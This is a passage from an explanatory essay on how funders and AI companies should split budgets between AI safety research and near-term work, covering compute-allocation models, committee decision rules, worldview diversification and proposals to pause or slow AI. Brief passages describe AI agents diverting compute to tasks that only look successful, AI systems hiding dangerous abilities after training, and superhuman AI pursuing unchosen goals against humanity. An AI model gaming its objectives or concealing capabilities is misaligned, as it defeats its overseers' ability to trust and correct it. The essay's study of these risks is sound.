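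*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI as human, similarly considers the experiments evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

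Warnings about extinction may not be a very effective way to get attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. It argues that existential risk has failed to produce lasting public engagement, and that messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise concern more. If so, warnings about extinction are unlikely to make the public neglect present harms, though they might still lead a few large donors to do so.

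Whether the director's safety research takes money from work on present harms depends on where its funding comes from. If a government has a fixed fund for making AI fairer and safer, every dollar spent on preventing a catastrophe is unavailable for reducing bias, whatever voters think about either. If an AI company pays for the research by training its next model more slowly, work on bias need not lose any funding.

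### What a company would choose

An AI company bears only part of the loss from a catastrophe, since even an owner who expects it to kill all 8 billion people may count only their own death as a loss.

The share formula gives a rough idea of how far a company's best share for safety falls below society's. At a 10% risk, society's best share in the illustration is 33%. A company that bears a tenth of the loss would choose 4.8%, the share society should choose if the risk were 1%. A company that bears a hundredth of the loss would choose 0.5%. Companies also keep only part of the benefit of their near-term work, which narrows the gap. If the company that bears a hundredth of the loss keeps a fifth of that benefit, it would choose 2.4%.

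*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread over many people, arrive late or are hard to trace. The victims are often outsiders. For example, a fake sexual image harms the person it depicts in ways that it doesn't harm the company behind the image generator. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), adds that firms in highly competitive markets tend to underinvest in safety when they have high fixed costs, low costs for each extra customer, and products that gain value as more people use them. AI companies fit this description fairly well, but most of the evidence comes from other industries. The report also notes that a risky release could damage a company's reputation. This gives companies a good reason to prevent failures that customers will notice and remember, but a much weaker reason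 to prevent a disaster that has never happened.

Competition can widen the gap. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models companies that divide scarce resources between safety and speed, which improves their chance of being first to build human-level AI. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more companies leads them to favour speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if such AI arrives. Once the market passes a critical size, companies race even though they expect success to leave them worse off, presumably because a company that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused the catastrophe. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public developer can improve the outcome in some versions of the model.

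Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, finds a similar problem in a model of ordinary businesses that use AI. The companies give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to tasks that look successful but that the owners don't want. More diversion across the economy raises the chance of a disaster that hits every company, but each investor treats that chance as fixed. A small, coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to checking the agents' work can therefore make people better off.

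Adding more checks doesn't always help. When every company checks more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly restores the agents' incentive to divert capacity. So the source of the money can matter as well as the amount. Pinter's results also depend on the structure of the economy. In a version of the model with two industries, the market can invest too little in AI. When Pinter asked leading language models for plausible figures, their central estimates implied that diversion was low and that the shared risk added little to it for now.

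Governments could make companies bear more of the loss through real insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes requiring leading AI companies to insure against catastrophes. Insurers would insist on minimum precautions and, unlike the companies, wouldn't have to choose between safety and other research. But nobody can insure against extinction, so premiums would leave out the risk with the largest gap between private and social losses.

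### Should customers or capability research pay?

Gan's model starts with a company that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers, which is the near-term work in this case. A regulator wants to lower the chance that people permanently lose control of AI during the 18 months of rapid progress that the model covers. The regulator can reduce service to customers only by a limited amount. It also can't delay any stage of progress by more than 12 months, because a rival might catch up.

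Risk comes from each month with an AI system at a given level of capability and from each step to a more capable system. Safety knowledge lowers both kinds of risk by the same proportion. Half of the usual learning continues without dedicated compute, for instance because the company studies systems already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute that safety research gets.

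The value of customers' services also grows with the square root of their compute, so the first chips they lose reduce that value the least. In Gan's main version, customers can give up 11.5% of the value of their services over the period, or about two months' worth. Their share of compute can then fall from 45% to 35.2%, while safety's share rises from 5% to 14.77%. Safety's share almost triples, but because of the square root, learning speeds up by only 36%. If the new shares stay constant, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

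The regulator could take the extra compute from capability research instead of from customers. This gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous stage, but it also makes each stage last longer. On balance, moving one percentage point of compute from capability research to safety removes 25% more danger than moving it from customers.

But it also delays the end of the period by 0.11 months, or about three days. The company no longer needs capability research once the period ends, so the delay matters most if the chips used for that research could then go straight to customers. The table shows how much danger each source removes per unit of lost service, in the model's units.

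| Customers' share of compute after the period ends | Compute taken from customers | Compute taken from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, because they can use all the freed chips | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45%, because they can't use any of them | 0.084 | 0.111 |

If customers can use all the freed chips, they would lose a lot from a delay, so it's better for them to give up some compute now. If they can't use any, perhaps because the company built those chips into a system for training, capability research should give up compute too. Customers and capability research are equally good sources of compute when customers would end up with 63.5% of the total.

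This threshold depends on how quickly extra compute loses its value to customers. If the value falls faster, so that services grow with the fourth root of compute, the threshold rises to 240%. Customers can't have more than 100% of the compute, so the chips should always come from capability research. If the value falls more slowly, with services growing as compute to the power of three quarters, the threshold drops to 43%, and the chips should come from customers even if they can't use any of the freed ones. Capability research also becomes the better source in both rows of the table once customers have given up about 30% of the value of their services, because each further chip is then so valuable to them.

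The starting shares also matter. If capability research uses more than 64% of compute (a separate figure from the 63.5% threshold), each percentage point taken from it causes less delay, and the compute for safety should come from it regardless of how many freed chips customers can use. Gan compares this with the financial filing Anthropic made before selling shares to the public, in which paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its spending on compute in the first half of 2026, leaving at least 73% for other uses. Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research, since Anthropic's customers already want more compute than they can get. However, the 73% also includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research may still have been below 64%.

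When the budget also includes capability research, resources for safety can come from there instead of from useful near-term work.

### Why safety spending should come early

Gan's best schedule for taking compute from customers starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research, then lowers that share in steps back to 5% when AI is halfway through its progress. Customers lose the same total value as with a constant safety share of 14.77%, but the chance of catastrophe is 51% instead of 58%. A simpler schedule does nearly as well, with a 52% chance of catastrophe. It gives safety about 26% of compute until AI has made 30% of its progress, and 5% after that.

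Safety research reduces more of the danger when it is done early. Customers also lose less, because the company has fewer chips at first and its models are less useful. When safety research is done early, letting the regulator also cut capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than another percentage point.

The advantage of doing safety research early could disappear if the research quickly became more productive, as it might if AI agents did more of it. Under Gan's assumptions, productivity would have to grow by more than 5.5% a month, nearly doubling in a year, before it could make sense to increase safety's compute relative to customers' over time. The model also assumes that the danger ends after 18 months. If some danger remains after that, later research has more to protect against, which weakens the case for acting early but doesn't reverse it under Gan's other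 assumptions.

### From a high risk to a remote one

Gan's main results start from a 75% or a 25% chance of catastrophe, both too high to count as a remote risk. The model begins with AI that can already automate coding and is about to advance very quickly. The AI researchers whose median answers were 5% and 10% could allow for AI never reaching that point.

The most important inputs are judgments. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the 25% from a group of forecasters. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The 40% also comes from the AI Futures Project, which had in mind rules requiring companies to make a case that their systems are safe. Gan chose to treat the figure as the effect of a pause.

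An appendix gives results for lower starting risks. With the best schedule, a 10% chance of catastrophe falls to 5.3%, and a 5% chance falls to 2.6%. The constant safety share stays at 14.77% because it doesn't depend on the risk. It depends on how much of the value of their services customers give up, which Gan set at 11.5%. A regulator could therefore use the model to find the best use of a given sacrifice, but not to decide whether a 1% risk justifies a sacrifice of 11.5%.

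The share formula can help answer that question, but only roughly. In Gan's model, raising safety's share from 5% to 14.77% removes about 38% of the accumulated danger, or about 35% per log-unit of effort. The earlier illustration assumed 5% per log-unit, and Jones's rough calculation implies 1%.

| Risk removed by each log-unit of safety research | Best safety share at a 1% risk |
|---|---|
| 1% (Jones) | 1% |
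| 5% (the illustration) | 4.8% |
| 35% (Gan) | 26% |

The probability of catastrophe, the size of the loss and the value of near-term work are the same in every row. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, even a remote risk could justify spending a quarter of the budget on it.

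## How can a split be justified when people disagree about the odds and the values?

Suppose the research director has to agree on her budget with a committee of three. One member puts the chance that advanced AI will prove dangerous at 0.01%, another at 1% and the third at 20%. They have heard one another's arguments, and none will change their estimate. They agree on what each plan would lose whether or not AI proves dangerous, counting the near-term benefits that safety spending displaces.

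| Safety share | Loss if AI proves safe | Loss if AI proves dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 |
| 5% | 5 | 50 |
| 30% | 30 | 35 |

The figures are hypothetical. A real catastrophe would be far larger compared with the cost of research, but small numbers make it easier to see how the committee's possible rules differ. A member who minimises expected loss will prefer a 5% share to nothing if she puts the chance of danger above about 9%, and a 30% share to 5% only if she puts it above 62.5%. So two of the members want to spend nothing on safety, and the third wants to spend 5%.

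### Averages, ranges and worst cases

The committee could average the three probabilities, which gives 7%. That is below 9%, so the committee would spend nothing. The third member's estimate supplies 95% of the total. If she claims 27% instead of 20%, the average rises to 9.3% and the committee switches to a 5% share. The first member can't offset this by claiming zero, since that lowers the average by only 0.003 percentage points. Anyone who expects the committee to average has a reason to exaggerate, and exaggerating upwards can move the average much further than exaggerating downwards.

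Using the middle estimate removes that incentive. The third member could say 90% and the middle estimate would still be 1%. But then the committee spends nothing however worried she is, even if she knows something the others don't.

A committee that distrusts all three numbers could treat every probability from 0.01% to 20% as possible and keep only the shares that do well across the whole range. It can drop the 30% share, which has a higher expected loss than the 5% share at every probability in the range. It can't choose between 0% and 5% this way, because each has the lower expected loss over part of the range.

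A committee could settle for shares that are never much worse than the best one. If the chance of danger is 20%, spending nothing loses 6 more than spending 5%. If the chance is 0.01%, spending 5% loses 5 more than spending nothing. So a committee that tolerates a shortfall of 5 would keep only the 5% share, one that tolerates 7 would keep both, and one that tolerates only 4 would keep neither. The members would have to choose the tolerance themselves, because the problem doesn't determine it.

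Under maximin, the committee ignores the probabilities and chooses the plan whose worst result is least bad. The worst losses are 100, 50 and 35, so it gives safety 30%. It would do the same if the last figure were 49, giving up 25 in the case where AI is safe in order to save 1 in the case where it isn't. All three members think the 30% share is a mistake, including the one who fears AI most.

### Minimax regret

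Regret is how much more a plan loses than the best plan would have lost in the same situation. Under minimax regret, the committee chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

| Safety share | Regret if AI proves safe | Regret if AI proves dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 65 | 65 |
| 5% | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| 30% | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The 5% share comes out best. Supporters of the insurance argument want something close to this, a modest share that anyone can defend without giving a probability.

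But the result depends on the losses. Suppose dangerous AI would do more harm and a small programme would prevent less of it, so the losses in that case are 200, 120 and 35. The largest regrets become 165, 85 and 30, and the rule selects the 30% share, which no member of the committee would choose. The members' probabilities haven't changed, and with these losses a member would need to put the chance of danger above about 23% to prefer 30% to 5%, so even the third member still wants 5%.

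The choice also depends on which options are on the list. The committee could return to the original losses and add a pause in AI development, which loses 50 if AI is safe and 10 if it is dangerous. The pause would be the best plan in the dangerous case, so the other plans' regrets in that case would rise to 90, 40 and 25. The largest regrets would be 90 for no spending, 40 for the 5% share, 30 for the 30% share and 50 for the pause. The committee would reject the pause but switch from the 5% share to the 30% share, which now has the smallest of these regrets.

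The committee can avoid both problems by measuring regret in expected losses, using each member's probability in turn. The largest regrets are 6, 5 and 30 with the original losses, and 12, 5 and 30 with the higher ones. The 5% share has the smallest maximum regret in both cases, and adding the pause doesn't change that. This seems the most defensible of the rules for this committee. It does bring back the disputed probabilities, though only the highest and lowest affect the result here. If a fourth member were certain that AI is dangerous, the range would widen enough that the higher losses would again lead to 30%.

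### Separate budgets for separate outlooks

People can agree on every probability and still not know what to enter in the table of losses. The donor's one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction was worth eight lives if she counted only people alive now and 10 million if she also counted future generations, and she can't use a forecast to choose between those numbers.

Holden Karnofsky faced this problem when he ran Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines a "worldview" as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. The beliefs may be about facts, morality or how to handle uncertainty. In his clearest example, campaigns against factory farming spare more than 200 hens from cages for each dollar, while a malaria charity buys a year of human life for about $100. If a year of a chicken's life matters as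 much as a year of a person's, the campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If chickens don't suffer in a way that matters, the campaigns do no good. The two causes do about the same good per dollar only if the value of a chicken falls within a very narrow range.

A funder who measures everything in one unit will tend to put all the money into one cause. Karnofsky instead recommended worldview diversification, which means putting substantial resources behind each worldview the funder finds highly plausible.

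Part of Karnofsky's case is about expected value. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one of them is five times as good a guide to giving as each of the others, and putting ten times as much money behind a worldview achieves only twice as much good. If a tenth of the budget achieves 1 unit of good under an ordinary worldview, splitting the budget equally achieves 14 units, while spending it all on the best worldview achieves 10. Concentrating the money would achieve more if the best worldview were more than nine times as good as each of the others, and Karnofsky accepts that a gap of several orders of magnitude would probably defeat his argument.

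Karnofsky also argues from fairness. People with different values could make a deal before they knew which of them would be rich. Each might promise that, if she ended up with far more money than the others, she would fund their causes as well as her own until returns fell off. By his rough figures, keeping the promise would halve what the rich person could achieve by her own standards and make everyone else far better off by theirs. *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, by Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of the money, compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets together and agree to split the winnings. But unlike the friends' agreement, the deal between worldviews is imaginary, so a funder who is confident in her own values may not feel bound by it.

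Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, a newer statement of the policy, relies most on the idea that some values can't be measured on a common scale. Coefficient Giving accepts that a funder who divides money this way won't maximise impact by any single standard, and it doesn't claim to have a precise formula for the division.

### What the foundation did with its money

In 2018, Open Philanthropy planned to divide its money into buckets, each with its own standard for judging grants. It thought it would probably recommend putting more than half toward improving humanity's long-term prospects, including work on AI. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. It chose this figure by intuition, judging that less than 1% would clearly be too small and more than 50% clearly too large.

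By late 2025, Coefficient Giving was setting the amount differently. It committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, choosing the sum to bring the two organisations' funding bars (the least good per dollar that each will accept) roughly level. GiveWell reported that this would be a little over 10% of the foundation's giving that year. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised the commitment to $1 billion. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that the foundation expected much more money to become available later, and that the larger sum should again help to level the bars. One of its leaders also saw the grants as a modestly valuable form of worldview diversification, while another thought that comparing the bars already covered this.

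Spending on AI safety grew at the same time. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the foundation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its main reasons were that very powerful AI might arrive sooner than it had thought and that organisations need time to grow before an expected wave of new donations. Neither reason is about values, so a worldview's budget can grow sixfold in two years without anyone's moral opinions changing.

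Outsiders cannot easily work out what share of the total now goes to AI safety. One commenter in *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that the foundation now features only selected grants on the pages of its individual funds.

Separate budgets could also settle the committee's dispute about odds. Under the share formula, with the same illustrative figures, the three members would choose safety shares of 0.05%, 4.8% and 50%. If each controls a third of the money and divides it that way, safety gets 18% of the total. But they will probably adjust to each other's choices. The third member wants half of the whole budget to go to safety, so she gives it her entire third. The other two then think safety has far too much and give it nothing. Safety ends up with 33%, more than the 26% it would have got if they had averaged their probabilities.

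### Bargaining between moral outlooks

People who spend separate budgets can also miss projects that would please everyone, such as safety research that also helps today's users. Bostrom (2009) sketched a way for one person to look for such compromises among moral theories, which he called "a kind of metaphor", and Newberry and Ord (2021) developed it in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. A person who doesn't know which moral theory is right imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be right. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and then vote on what she should do.

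Suppose the director has 60% credence in an outlook that favours near-term work and 40% in one that favours safety. Under majority rule, the near-term delegates would win every vote. Newberry and Ord prefer a lottery in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. The near-term delegates then face a 40% chance of getting nothing, so they have a reason to compromise. If each side values its own favourite project at 1, the other side's at 0 and a joint project at 0.7, the lottery is worth 0.6 to one side and 0.4 to the other, and both do better by voting for the joint project. In Newberry and Ord's proposal, the delegates believe that there will be a lottery, but the option with the most votes actually wins, so the director never has to act on a fringe option that won by luck.

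The parliament avoids fanaticism by allotting delegates according to the director's credence in each theory, regardless of how much is at stake under it. If the director has 1% credence in a theory on which 10^52 future lives matter, that theory gets one delegate in a hundred.

It has a serious weakness that it shares with ordinary elections. Suppose that three outlooks have a third of the delegates each.

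| Outlook | Best share | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research is a waste of money | 0% | 5% | 30% |
| A moderate programme is best, but some research is essential | 5% | 30% | 0% |
| A small programme only creates false confidence | 30% | 0% | 5% |

Two thirds of the delegates prefer 0% to 5%, two thirds prefer 5% to 30%, and two thirds prefer 30% to 0%. If the director compares the shares two at a time, her decision depends on the order of the comparisons. Newberry and Ord regard this as a major theoretical defect. The problem shrinks as the parliament considers more decisions together, but a parliament that settled a lifetime's decisions at once would be far too complicated to offer practical guidance.

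Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the debate with a formula from economics. For each outlook, they take the gain from an agreement compared with what would happen if the talks failed, and raise it to the power of the person's credence in that outlook. The best agreement is the one that makes the product of these numbers as large as possible. If each of the director's two outlooks values only its own share of the money, and would get nothing without an agreement, she should choose the safety share *s* that maximises

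(1 − *s*)^0.6 × *s*^0.4.

The answer is 40%, the same as her credence in the outlook that favours safety. The logarithm of this expression is the share formula again, with her credence in each outlook in place of the value of the work.

The result depends on what would happen if the talks failed. If the near-term outlook would keep half of the money and the other half would be wasted, the same calculation gives safety 20%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if the talks failed, because the bargaining is only a metaphor. They tentatively conclude that their method is worse than at least one version of a simpler approach, which multiplies each outlook's values by its probability and adds the results. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a version of the bargaining in which each theory receives resources in proportion to the person's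 credence in it, which gives the bargaining a definite starting point.

All these methods need a probability for each moral outlook. One person can supply her own, but a committee that can't agree on the chance that AI is dangerous is unlikely to agree on the chance that future generations matter as much as people alive today.

### Should a small donor pick one cause?

A donor with $100,000 can object that none of this applies to her. Her gift is too small to change the return on the next dollar in any large field. If safety research is the best use of her first dollar, it is also the best use of her last, and an even split would send half her gift to something she considers second best. Investors spread their money because a large loss could ruin them, but Coefficient Giving points out that philanthropy has no equivalent of bankruptcy. If the donor is wrong, the only loss is the good her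 gift could have done elsewhere.

Karnofsky accepts the objection. He doesn't think diversification makes sense for an individual who gives $100 or even $100,000 a year, or for anyone who is highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

The director's $100 million may also be small by now. Karnofsky guessed in 2016 that returns in fields such as AI safety would fall sharply once a funder gave much more than tens of millions of dollars a year. A $100 million budget would have been large enough to run into that problem then. Now that one foundation alone is committing more than $1 billion a year, the same budget lowers the return on the next dollar much less, so diminishing returns give the director less reason to split it.

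Other replies may still apply to her. If she can't compare two outlooks at all, she has no single best option to fund. In that case, the objection doesn't prove that she must fund only one option, but it doesn't follow that she should split the money.

A director who thinks near-term work is better today could also reasonably pay for a small safety team so that she can expand it later if she changes her mind. Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one full-time employee on a cause, with part-time help from a few colleagues, and expected the benefit of further staff to fall quickly. This reason is much weaker for a donor who gives $100,000 a year and employs nobody.

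Small donors can also act like one large donor if they all take the same advice. *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell*, another forum post, discusses the worry that one mistake can spread through the whole system when a single funder with a single mindset provides most of a field's money. Donors can address this by backing different causes from one another, without any of them splitting her own gift. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) expresses a similar hope that global health will come to depend less on any one funder, including Coefficient Giving.

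### Is a fixed percentage a truce?

A director can justify keeping the same percentage when her budget doubles, because the share formula gives the same result for a budget of any size. But she should change the percentage when one of the formula's inputs changes, such as the probability of catastrophe.

When people choose a percentage because they can't agree on the odds and the values, it is closer to a compromise. This has practical advantages. Stable budgets help staff plan, which is one reason Open Philanthropy preferred them, and committee members no longer gain anything by exaggerating. But a compromise reflects the members' bargaining power as well as the evidence. If the committee settles on 5% because that was the most the first two members would accept, nobody should later cite the 5% as evidence that the risk is small.

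The members can also agree in advance on what would change the percentage. Open Philanthropy imagined a deal of this kind between a worldview focused on the long-term future and one focused on the present. Long-term causes would get more money than planned if the risk of civilisation permanently collapsing within 100 years seemed to rise above a certain level, and present causes would get more if it seemed to fall below another level. The committee can't use this deal because its members disagree about the risk, but they could base a deal on an observation instead.

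Suppose they plan a test of whether AI systems still hide dangerous abilities after developers have trained them not to. All three members think there is a 50% chance that the systems will if AI is dangerous and a 5% chance if it is safe. The table shows how each member should update and what safety share she would then prefer, given the original losses.

| Estimate before the test | If the systems hide abilities | If they don't |
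|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1%, prefers 0% | 0.005%, prefers 0% |
| 1% | 9.2%, prefers 5% | 0.5%, prefers 0% |
| 20% | 71%, prefers 30% | 12%, prefers 5% |

The test can't make the members agree, but if they adopt the share the middle member prefers, they know beforehand that a bad result will raise it from nothing to 5%. Such a rule is easier to accept before anyone knows whom the result will favour.

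Evidence about the losses should count as well. If safety methods that worked on small models failed on large ones, each dollar of research would remove less risk, and the case for that kind of research would weaken. Other funders' decisions also matter. In 2026 GiveWell lowered its funding bar from eight to six times its benchmark, so the last dollar it directs now does about a quarter less good. But the rapid growth in safety funding has probably lowered returns there too, so GiveWell's change doesn't clearly favour moving money from global health to safety.

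One year without a catastrophe should change very little. If the third member spreads her 20% probability evenly over the next 20 years, that year lowers it to about 19%.

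## When is a small research share the wrong response?

The committee rejected a pause, and every other option on its list let AI development continue and changed only the amount of safety research done alongside it. Many people who reject a small share for safety research think development itself has to slow down or stop.

### The case for stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the most pessimistic view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers adjust a huge network until it performs well in training, rather than writing an AI system's goals line by line, and they can't yet identify those goals by inspecting the network. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system much smarter than people to end up with goals nobody chose and to pursue them at humanity's expense. They argue that engineers usually learn from failures, but the first serious failure of such a system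 would kill everyone. They compare the present science to alchemy and think research at this pace can't produce a reliable method in time.

They therefore want an international ban. To enforce it, they suggest a limit on unmonitored computing power as low as eight of the best AI chips of 2024.

If someone who shares their outlook puts a 95% chance of catastrophe into the share formula and leaves the other illustrative figures unchanged, safety research gets 83% of the budget. But that person would also doubt that the research works. If each log-unit of research removed 0.1% of the risk instead of 5%, the best share would be only 8.7%. So someone almost sure of disaster can recommend a small research budget, because they think the money would do more good in a campaign for a ban. Soares's institute moved this way in 2024, when it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research.

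Anthropic's agents fixed some faults in small models, but this is only weak evidence against the claim that research can't succeed, because those models weren't capable of resisting the fix. A person can also want a ban without being nearly certain of doom. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and expects research to halve it still faces a 10% chance of catastrophe. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that two American politicians, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

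### Slowing down so that research can catch up

Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow AI development rather than stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he says a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He compares learning about dangerous AI from the models of that period to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks current models are informative enough that an extra year or two of alignment work, before AI reaches critical levels, could greatly reduce the risk.

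More time can substitute for a larger share. If a company spends a constant 6% of its research budget on safety but takes two years instead of one to reach a dangerous level of capability, it does as much safety research as it would have done in one year at 12%. It may learn more over the two years, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

Anthropic's own steps so far are modest. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It is also testing a 14-day wait before using a new leading model to make later ones more capable, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*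 (2026), he called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks may be substantial in that race, but it is less than an eighth of the extra year he hopes for.

Amodei also admits that delaying AI has drawbacks. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

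The AI Futures Project would go further. Its options include a required minimum for safety compute and a rule that companies could use AI for AI research only if that AI had finished training about nine months earlier. It prefers a limit on the risk itself, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with independent assessors estimating the risk.

The group admits that this limit is enormously high, since American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure only about once in a billion flight-hours. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together have a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the rules slowed them to 30 months, the chance would rise to 60%. A monthly limit therefore must be stricter the longer the slowdown.

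It lists other drawbacks too. A fixed limit on research compute gains most of its time while AI is still fairly weak, although extra time is more useful later. Companies will press the risk assessors for favourable estimates, and a government could use the estimates to punish a company it dislikes. The group thinks China would need roughly a year to catch up if American companies halted, so a slowdown by those companies alone would gain about that much time. An international agreement could last for decades, but unused chips would pile up in the meantime, so AI could advance very fast if the agreement collapsed.

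Governments would also have to check that everyone was complying. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes.

In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, propose setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research and slowing down only if a company crosses one. The government would then encourage the company to move chips and staff from that research into safety, society's defences or new uses of existing AI. Progress might still be much faster than it is today.

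They warn that slowing AI could mean less economic growth and fewer new cures. But they think unprepared politicians might react to a crisis with something worse, such as a ban on data centres. For now, they prefer measures that would have little downside if the fears prove wrong, including a budget of at least $84 million a year for the government's centre for testing AI.

This plan suits people who think a catastrophe is unlikely, because they make the large sacrifice only if the danger starts to look real. Like Hanson's case for waiting, it depends on a warning that comes early enough, but it also needs tools built beforehand. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes preparing such tools from using them. Until the attack on Hugging Face, he thought it premature to force companies to slow down, but he wanted to prepare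 the option and thought the companies were "massively underinvesting" in safety even for their own good.

### Is AI worth the risk at all?

Before Jones turned to how much society should spend on making AI safer, he asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) when society should use a dangerous AI. In the paper's simplest model, each year of using AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. People can stop at any time, keep their gains and face no further risk.

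A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. A 1% risk of losing it therefore costs as much as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should start. As they get richer, another 10% matters less to them and their lives matter more. They should stop when

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ risk = 10% ÷ 1% = 10.

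How soon they reach that point depends on their risk aversion.

| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

With a risk aversion of 1, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With a risk aversion of 2, they should stop taking that risk in less than five years. The level of risk that Growiec and Prettner calculate as tolerable is similarly sensitive to risk aversion.

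If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss is 12% of consumption, and people should never start using AI, whatever their risk aversion. The share of research given to safety would then be too small unless it brought the annual risk below about 1.7%. Research that cut the risk from 2% to 1.6% would make AI worth using, so its benefit would be much larger than you would expect from a reduction of 0.4 percentage points.

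Jones found that people should accept far more risk if AI also lengthens lives. Extra consumption is worth less to people as they get richer, but an extra year of life stays valuable. Suppose AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, and people discount future years by 1% annually. Their discounted remaining life expectancy rises from 50 to about 67 years. Even if they got no richer, they would break even at a 25% chance of immediate extinction, and risk aversion doesn't affect this figure.

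Delaying AI also does more harm if AI would lengthen lives. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of humanity. Even if AI would have saved all of them, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for the total risk can't justify such a delay on those terms, because even removing all of the risk would fall short of that threshold. In the AI Futures Project's example, where slowing down cuts the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to 40%, the delay is easy to justify. AI almost certainly wouldn't save everyone who died in a given year, so the true threshold is lower than 0.75 points, though it is higher if a slowdown only postpones the danger.

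### Stronger defences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think estimates of the odds of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue for resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, leaving time to adapt. They also think limits on who may build powerful AI would be hard to enforce and would concentrate it in a few hands, so a single failure would do more damage.

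Defences can work against phishing where a safer AI model would not. A request for a polite email about an invoice gives a model no sign that a criminal will send it. The recipient's email system can check the sender and the link, and these checks work equally well against emails that criminals write themselves.

Defences like this pay off even if AI turns out to be harmless. Suppose $1 million spent on detecting new diseases prevents $2.9 million of losses from natural outbreaks. At a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe, it also prevents $2 million of losses from attacks that use AI.

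| Chance of an AI catastrophe | Return on $1 million of disease detection | Return on the director's first $1 million of safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4.9 million | $10 million |
| 0.1% | $3.1 million | $1 million |

The research director should choose safety research if she trusts the 1% estimate. If she can't decide between the two estimates, disease detection is the safer choice, since it beats the $3 million from near-term work in both rows.

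Resilience is least useful when attackers move faster than defenders. Fist and colleagues note that companies can use a new AI model to find and fix software weaknesses before attackers get the model, but that defences against an engineered virus are much harder to prepare. Resilience also offers little protection against an AI system that can find a way around any defence. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system will appear suddenly, but a funder who takes that possibility seriously still needs research on the AI systems themselves.

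### Spending nothing

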